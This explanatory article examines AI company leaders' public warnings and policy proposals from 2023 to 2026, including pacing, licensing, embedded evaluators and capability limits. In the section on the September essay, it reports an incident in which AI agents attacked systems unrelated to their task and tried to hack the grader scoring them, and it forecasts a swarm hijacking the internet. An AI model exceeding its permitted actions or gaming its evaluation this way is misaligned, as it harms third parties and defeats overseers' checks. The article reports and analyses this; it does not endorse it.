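# Public statements by AI company leaders as a safety practice

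## What does it mean to treat a company leader's public statements as a safety practice?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers of advanced AI should slow down enough to build it safely. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, chief executive and president of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic to sell such AI, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

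AI company leaders regularly write essays, give interviews, testify before legislatures and sign joint declarations about how fast AI is advancing and what harm it could do. Some of them consider this part of making AI safe. In explaining why he helped found Anthropic, Amodei lists sharing detailed risk analyses with the public alongside technical research and careful development. He expected this sharing to improve "the quality of societal oversight". Some outsiders take a similar view. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, has experts grade nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's 37 indicators include whether company leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks and speak about them in public.

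Others are scornful. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the news about Altman could have come from a satirical newspaper. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics".

### Terms

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the group has no clear boundary. When choosing companies to grade, the Future of Life Institute also includes firms that once had a leading model and still invest heavily in new ones, which is roughly why it kept the Chinese company DeepSeek in its 2026 edition. Capabilities are what a model can do, as shown in tests or in use, such as writing working software or finding a security flaw. Superintelligence means AI that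 far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Altman and Brockman write about it as still to come.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People use the phrase for two different stages of that process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant the growing share of AI development that AI now performs. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who sees the phrase in a headline could easily mistake the partial process for the complete one.

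Public engagement covers what a company's leaders tell the general public or its representatives about AI progress and risk, excluding product announcements. It is separate from the formal documents that companies publish about their models, such as system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, a company assesses the severe harms its models could cause and its protections against them.

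### The information gap

What AI company leaders say matters mainly because they can see things other people cannot. A company trains and tests a model, and its staff use it, before anyone outside can try it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the large companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. The lead can be longer, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of their own systems, raises the possibility that companies will have strategic and economic reasons never to release their most advanced models.

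Public tests only partly close this gap. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks on which anyone can compare models, is a reasonable guide to what a released model can do, but it doesn't measure how much that model speeds up the development of the next one. Anthropic makes this point and then supplies internal figures. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Outsiders could not have supplied that figure or a well-informed reason to distrust it.

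Officials have trouble getting this information because much of it is commercially valuable. To oversee a company's internal use of AI, they would need to know what the systems do, how they performed in tests and what has gone wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) accepts that companies have legitimate trade secrets here and legitimate fears that forced disclosures would leak to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also found no standard procedure for reporting publicly on models that a company uses only internally. For now, much of what voters and officials know about the newest systems depends on what the companies choose to tell them.

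Part of the gap comes from how people use AI, not from secrecy. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI mostly as a search engine and for writing better emails, with an Anthropic data scientist who spends every working day watching it improve. The manager could try harder tasks on a model already on sale but mostly doesn't have time. So when a leader describes what AI can do, some of it is unavailable to the audience, and some is available but they haven't seen it.

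Insiders' private information gives them only a limited advantage. Redwood Research reports that some company employees have moderately changed their views on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, because of what they learned on the inside. Other researchers at frontier companies say the private information would not change someone's views that much. The advantage seems to lie mostly in timing and detail. A chief executive knows how capable the next model is sooner than the rest of the world, and with better numbers, but forecasts its effects on employment or politics from much the same evidence as everyone else.

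### Forms and subjects

The form of a statement affects what people can learn from it. In an essay, the leader controls everything, including what to leave out, but has room to make an argument. Amodei's November essay is about 4,000 words long and includes an outline for legislation. In an interview, someone else picks the questions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Questions can also reveal what a leader doesn't know. The Future of Life Institute records that Amodei, when pressed about a strike in the US military campaign against Iran, conceded that he did not know how his company's system had been used, an admission unlikely to appear in a prepared text. In testimony, the questions come from lawmakers, who have the power to act on the answers.

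A joint statement gives up detail to gain broader support. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their signatures show that three competitors were willing to endorse the same concern, but they reveal very little about what any of them would do about it.

The release of internal measurements is the newest of these forms and in some ways the most useful, because readers can compare the numbers from one quarter to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal scores for perplexity, a measure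 of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wrote that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing the scores despite this. The weakness of this form is that the company chooses the measure and does the measuring. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, monitor its figures.

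Leaders' statements take many forms, but most concern the pace of progress, security, or effects on society. On pace, Amodei put the chance of AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 to 95 percent. Security includes criminals and terrorists misusing a model, thieves stealing it, and the model itself escaping human control. Statements about society focus on work, as when Amodei warned in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Long statements usually mix all three subjects, and it helps to assess them separately because a leader may be well placed to describe the next model but not the labour market. Outsiders can also test a claim about a model's abilities soon after its release, but they may need years of statistics to settle a claim about jobs.

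### Where public engagement ends

A warning about a powerful AI model can be hard to tell apart from advertising, because anyone who gives the warning is also claiming that the model is powerful. Anthropic discusses the danger of losing control over AI in the same article where it reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster, on a task where a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. Both a safety researcher and a prospective customer could use the speedup figure. As Axios put it, critics tend to hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when such warnings come from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development.

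Lobbying targets particular laws, and much of it happens out of public view. The Future of Life Institute assesses lobbying under a separate indicator, where it notes, for example, that OpenAI pressed European officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Testimony can be both lobbying and a public statement, and the institute accepts it as evidence for both indicators. When Altman appeared before the US Senate in 2023, he urged lawmakers to require federal licences and external audits to contain the risks of AI. His testimony was both a public warning and a request for specific rules, with no obvious way to separate the two.

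Legally required disclosure is what a company must report under a rule such as California's SB 53. Leaders can still use formal documents of this general type when they appeal to the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a technical assessment with passages blacked out, yet Amodei links to it in his September essay as an example of the company's efforts to inform people about AI risks. The report is a formal disclosure, like a system card, but his decision to send general readers to it is public engagement.

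A whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing, often against the wishes of those in charge. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from Anthropic after four months and publicly accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives", is harder to classify. Coxon had no leadership role and, like a whistleblower, spoke against an employer. But Axios describes the message as a general alarm that Amodei and others had been sounding for years, and mentions no concealed fact that it revealed. Anthropic's alignment-science lead, who stayed at the company, then agreed publicly that AI could kill humanity and put his own odds of that within the next decade at over 10 percent. A senior employee who speaks for himself and keeps his job falls somewhere between a whistleblower and a company spokesman.

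### A test for safety value

Calling a public statement a safety practice puts it in the same class as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. Those practices are meant to make some harm less likely, and people can check whether they do. It seems fair to hold statements to the same standard. A statement meets that standard if it gives people information or commitments that change their decisions in ways that lower risk. For example, a legislator might vote differently on a bill, a hospital might patch its software this month instead of next year, or a rival company might match a promise.

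This standard is more demanding than the Future of Life Institute's. The institute looks at how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders speak about catastrophic outcomes, and treats willingness to speak as a sign of a precautionary approach. A leader could do well on all of these measures without influencing anybody. The institute's experts also grade whole groups of indicators at once and choose their own weights, so a reader cannot tell how much leaders' words contributed to a company's grade. The institute is also not a disinterested judge of what leaders should say, since another of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

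A sincere statement can still fail as a safety practice. Altman and Brockman may mean every word when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Legislators can do little with the proposal until someone supplies those details. With Pachocki's perplexity scores, which came out the week before, officials at least have a number to debate.

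A statement can count as a safety practice even if it serves the speaker's interests. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, and a reputation for prudence may well be worth money to a newly listed company. In the essay, Amodei promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. If staff find a dangerous flaw during the wait, the risk is lower whatever his reasons were for making the promise. His reasons do bear on the separate question of whether anyone should expect him to keep it.

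People who favour warnings may not like some consequences of this standard. A vivid account of what a new model can do might frighten lawmakers into useful action, or it might persuade a competitor to hurry, which would change a decision but make matters worse. An accurate reassurance can also meet the standard. Mensch thinks the biggest near-term risk from AI is its influence on how people think and vote. If he is right, and talk of extinction draws attention away from that risk, then telling people so also contributes to safety.

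A statement's effect is also hard to predict from its wording. Amodei's warnings to Axios over several years got a much smaller response than Coxon's, which drew 142 million views on X and prompted members of Congress to call for new regulation within about a day. Axios attributed the difference to tone and timing. The speaker's position may also have mattered, since Coxon had just quit a job at one of the accused companies, which Amodei still runs.

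## What have AI company leaders told the public since 2023?

### 2023: licences, tests and extinction

The heads of AI companies became well known in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their warnings were severe from the start. In a blog post that February, which Hagy (2023) quotes, Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligent system "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic government with a decisive lead in the technology could do the same.

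On 16 May he took this message to a US Senate subcommittee, saying, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He asked for a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Developers would have to meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the open internet, and independent auditors would check the results. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects whose models stayed below a set level of capability.

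Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a letter on superintelligence. They thought AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years. AI Business reported in *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* that they wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, an idea that got less notice at the time. It came back in 2026 under the name of pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

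On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best-known statement of the period, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. So did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now heads Microsoft AI. The organisers kept the text short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. As a result, it includes no probability, date or specific policy proposal, and does not explain how AI might kill everyone.

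Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not sign. Musk had already signed a more demanding open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, which called for all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July and was more specific about the harm he feared. He grouped the risks by when they might arrive and focused on one he placed two to three years away, that AI might give people the expertise most of them lack to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He asked Congress to protect chips and models from theft, require rigorous safety tests before companies release powerful new models, and fund research into how to do such tests. He compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly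 designed.

### 2024 and 2025: the turn towards benefits

OpenAI's public statements became more optimistic between 2023 and 2024. In July 2023, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote on OpenAI's behalf that nobody had a solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. In March 2024, OpenAI signed an industry letter about a "collective responsibility" to maximise AI's benefits and mitigate its risks, but Davalos (2024) found no specific actions in it. That November, Altman said that AI in its current form was well suited to alignment and that avoiding harm would be easier than it might seem (Fortune, 2024). Altman may have had good technical reasons for the change, but the public had no simple way to check them.

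In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which a company could run as millions of copies at once. He thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. With its help, he argued, biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He wrote with similar optimism about mental health, poverty, democracy and the meaning of work. He explained that he had said little about benefits before partly because an AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist. He still considered the risks serious, and wrote that most people underestimated both how good and how bad the outcome could be.

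Altman went further in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems capable of original insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He was optimistic about nearly all of this, but on risk he asked developers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

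The leaders' policy requests shrank along with their warnings. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, two years after he had asked for a licensing agency. Amodei kept asking for legislation, but mostly for disclosure laws. He later defended this choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but unclear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written that early, he argued, could have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He had seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up nearly all of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore backed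 laws, including California's SB 53, that required companies to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents.

This is a reasonable argument, but it makes his record look steadier than it was. In his 2023 testimony, he asked for mandatory tests before release, which goes well beyond disclosure. Both men asked for strong controls in 2023, for much less in 2024 and 2025, and for strong controls again in 2026, with Altman shifting further in both directions.

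### The return of warnings in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a gloomy companion to his hopeful essay on AI's benefits. He described five kinds of danger: AI systems that act against their makers, individuals who use AI to cause mass destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects of rapid change. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but the remedies he proposed were modest: transparency laws first, stricter rules if evidence of danger grew, and limits on selling advanced chips to China.

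By June Amodei considered that evidence sufficient. His main evidence in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He now wanted the US government to regulate the most advanced models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block models that posed unacceptable risks. To limit abuse of this power, he proposed confining it to those four dangers and adding safeguards against political favouritism.

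Much of the June essay is about other subjects. Amodei proposed wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, faster approval of new drugs, and a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He also rejected the common industry view that AI suffers from poor marketing. He wrote that people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should".

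OpenAI's messages that summer were milder. In a June note, covered by TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, Altman and Pachocki said they did not want a future in which everything was automated. OpenAI called itself optimistic but "clear-eyed about the risks" in the note, and emphasized spreading power widely. Altman returned to this in an August interview, covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He worried that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say.

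In 2026, the first large call for pacing AI development came from employees. In July, staff at the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They wrote that AI might be close to automating AI research and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

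### The reasoning of the September essay

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for a slowdown. In June he had cautioned against getting ahead of the evidence, but two developments over the summer changed his mind.

The first was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the start of the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He added that this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

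The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their performance. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm with similar motives and greater skill might be able to take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast extrapolates mostly from one case. Amodei answered that objection in part by pointing to similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

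He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown earlier. He wrote that in 2023 the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, so studying them to learn how to control advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models misbehave in complicated ways that researchers can learn from, so another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that companies spent it on alignment.

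The argument is stronger for laboratory research than for politics. Amodei also wanted more time for the public to deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have used time to deliberate in 2023 whether or not the models were worth studying. The signers of the 2023 pause letter asked for time partly to develop better systems of governance.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

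1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei took the idea from banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. He committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would raise legal problems, so governments would have to help.
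3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their current lead. He has since said that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. That is less than the "year or two" he hoped to gain, so gaining that much time seems to depend on either widening the lead, for instance through tighter chip export controls, or persuading China to slow down as well.

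### Two proposals on one day

Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" within hours of the September essay. Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin. The discussion then moved from how fast AI should advance to how capable it should become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) described an "emerging push" at a Berkeley conference in early October to consider limits on how smart a language model may be. In an interview on 18 November, Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

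Both companies published proposals on 30 November. Amodei offered five principles for a US law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, explains them one by one:

- A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed third parties would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
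- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- At set levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The first three build on his earlier requests. The waiting period is new, and Parekh believed no head of a frontier company had proposed one before. The power to block training also goes further than the June essay, in which the government could only block or deter deployment. This follows from the change in what he fears, because if the greatest danger is AI that speeds up AI research, much of the harm could happen inside a company before it releases anything.

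Amodei also said Anthropic was taking several steps voluntarily. It was adopting its 14-day version of the wait, had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work. He called these steps experiments.

Altman and Brockman's post has two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Under the second, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure, and would set the first threshold according to how well people are still able to monitor models' behaviour.

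The second principle in OpenAI's post is close to Amodei's fifth. The first would limit how far AI may get ahead of people, and it has no counterpart in Amodei's list, which restricts how companies build AI and how fast. Such a limit addresses a worry that remains even if AI is developed carefully, since a well-behaved AI might still leave people with little say over their future. But the limit would move as companies' safety methods improve, so it may not restrain them much. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, commenting on the post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Amodei's proposal is much easier to turn into law, since it specifies who would test, what they could block and how many days a company would wait.

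They also differ on what they would give up. Altman and Brockman are willing to forgo superintelligence if necessary. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of the legislative outline but complained that Amodei asserts that AI can be developed safely more than he argues for it.

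### Where other leaders stand

Most of the other leaders have responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which makes it possible to compare them on one question.

Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the September essay appeared. Berkowitz treated this as a shock, saying that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk did stay out of the July 2026 statement, but he signed the pause letter in 2023. He has built AI despite regularly saying that it could lead to human extinction. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic.

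Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, was more guarded. He wrote that evening, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct." He had long favoured international institutions. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested starting with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

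Suleyman has focused more on what kind of AI to build. In a November 2025 essay he promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people. He preferred systems with firm limits, aimed at problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, to an unbounded, highly autonomous one. He rejected talk of a race to artificial general intelligence, and said the following month that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us". This promise covers only Microsoft's products and does not address what should happen if a competitor builds the kind of system he rejects. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was among those who endorsed Amodei's call in September, according to Parekh.

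Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated AI slowdown. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", which gives companies a "strong natural incentive" to solve the problem. Legal liability would add to that pressure. He considers safety the job of each company (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026) and accepts that a company might pause its own work over a safety concern (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

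His argument is convincing for faults that customers notice. A company whose agent deletes a user's files will lose that user. Customers have less reason to punish a company whose agents harm somebody else, and no chance to do so when the company uses the dangerous system only internally. Liability covers some of those cases, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay. Mowshowitz wants to keep liability but thinks, for similar reasons, that it is not enough on its own.

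Huang is the most scornful of the warnings. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, so it could lose a lot of business in a slowdown. In a September CBS interview quoted in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026), he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would bring the end of the world and called the warnings "irresponsible". He still considered concerns about AI safety legitimate. He saw safety as an engineering problem that companies should focus on solving, and thought they should answer to existing laws when they fail.

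Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, saw a sharp hardening in these remarks, because weeks earlier Huang had said that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina relied on an excerpt in which Huang urged the industry to go as fast as it can. In the fuller interview, Huang added a limit to this advice: "but not faster than we should". Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reported that Huang said on a podcast days later that if companies insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". His position seems fairly consistent. He thinks a company that cannot control its AI should stop, but he doesn't believe any of them are really in that situation.

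Huang and Amodei disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Huang denied that the world would end by 2030. Amodei's September forecast was about a hijacked internet and enormous economic damage, which could happen without ending the world. They disagree directly about the law. Huang claims that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". In November Amodei wrote that new rules should not weaken existing liability and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim. Huang may be right about the second step of the September plan, though, since competitors who agree to limit their own progress could violate antitrust law.

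### From 2023 to 2026

The risks leaders name have become more specific. In 2023 they spoke of extinction in general terms, and Amodei warned that future models might make biological attacks easier. Those fears remain, but by late 2026 the leading example was a set of misbehaving agents that already existed. Automated AI research, once treated as a distant possibility, became one of the four dangers for which Amodei wants mandatory tests. Altman and Brockman added the worry that people might lose their role in directing the future even without a disaster.

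The time horizons in these statements have shortened, most clearly for harm. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote about the next ten years, and Amodei told senators to expect a serious biological risk in two to three years. His September 2026 warning about a botnet covered the next six to twelve months. His dates for powerful AI have moved less. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and in June 2026 he said it was likely within another year or two if progress continued at the same rate.

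AI company leaders have changed what they ask government to regulate. In 2023 Altman and Amodei mainly wanted the government to check models before the public could use them. Amodei's current outline also covers training, internal use and the time between one model and the next, and the White House has since endorsed steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The oldest proposal, the limit on yearly growth that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in May 2023, has changed least. It still has no agreed number, although its supporters now have a candidate unit of measurement.

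## How could a leader's public warning make AI safer?

Defenders of public engagement make five arguments about how a leader's warning could lower risk by changing what people do. Each depends on a chain of premises, at least one of which could easily be false.

### Earlier preparation

The simplest argument is that a warning gives society more time to prepare. Company leaders learn what the next models can do before other people do. If they share this publicly, officials and citizens will believe enough of it to act. Some useful precautions take a long time, so starting early leaves society less exposed when the models arrive.

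Institutions are probably too slow to act within the time a warning gives them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law did not enter into force until August 2024. When Amodei warned in September of a hijacked internet, he put the danger six to twelve months away, so he could not expect a law like that in time.

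Many preparations take less time than legislation, though. A bank can fix its software in weeks, and a government can move staff to a new threat without passing a law. AI companies can also delay the danger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some slow preparations are worth starting even if the danger is uncertain. In July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement, for example, employees asked for tools for slowing AI down, which nobody could build in the middle of an emergency.

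### Showing rivals that others would accept limits

Another argument is that public statements help competitors coordinate:

1. Some companies would slow down if they expected their main rivals to do the same.
2. They keep racing partly because they doubt that the rivals would.
3. A public statement reduces that doubt.
4. Once companies are confident enough, they can settle on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

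Whether the first premise is true depends on what the companies want. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If that is right, reassurance is useless, because a company that learns its rival will hold back has even more to gain by racing. Reassurance can help only if companies prefer joint restraint to winning alone.

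As a made-up example, suppose a company values the outcome at 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A statement that raises its estimate from a half to three-quarters would change its decision. But if it values racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice however likely the rival is to hold back.

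The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a further difficulty in 1990. Even a company that intends to race benefits if its rivals slow down, so it has good reason to say that it favours restraint. Its rivals therefore learn little from the statement unless it comes with a sacrifice or something they can check.

The events of 12 September 2026 are the best test of this argument so far. Amodei published his call for a slowdown at 10 a.m. Eastern time. By Berkowitz's timeline, Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. The three replies contained only one commitment. Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post that *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduced in full. He gave no date and named no limit on how fast OpenAI's models could improve.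 Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which committed SpaceXAI to nothing, and Hassabis endorsed a direction but left the details open.

Amodei had not promised to slow down either. The only step he took alone was to let evaluators in, and Umoh noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that his limits on pace depended on coordination across the industry. By the end of the day, the heads of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace, but none had agreed to slow down by any particular amount.

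The companies probably learned less from the exchange than everyone else did. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had signed the July statement along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A few days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. The posts made the leaders' agreement common knowledge. Each leader now knew that the others' employees, customers and regulators had all seen them agree, which makes it more embarrassing to back out.

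Not every rival agreed with the July statement. According to Semafor, Zuckerberg argued when it appeared that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised to find so much doom in the discussion. The companies found it much easier to agree on inspection than on how fast to develop AI. On 29 September, Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

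### Why rivals cannot simply agree

An agreement on speed might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. The usual example is a cartel that fixes prices, but customers also lose if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Courts condemn the most blatant restraints automatically and judge the rest under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

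That comparison doesn't fit safety well. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry could not escape that choice by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a rather similar argument.

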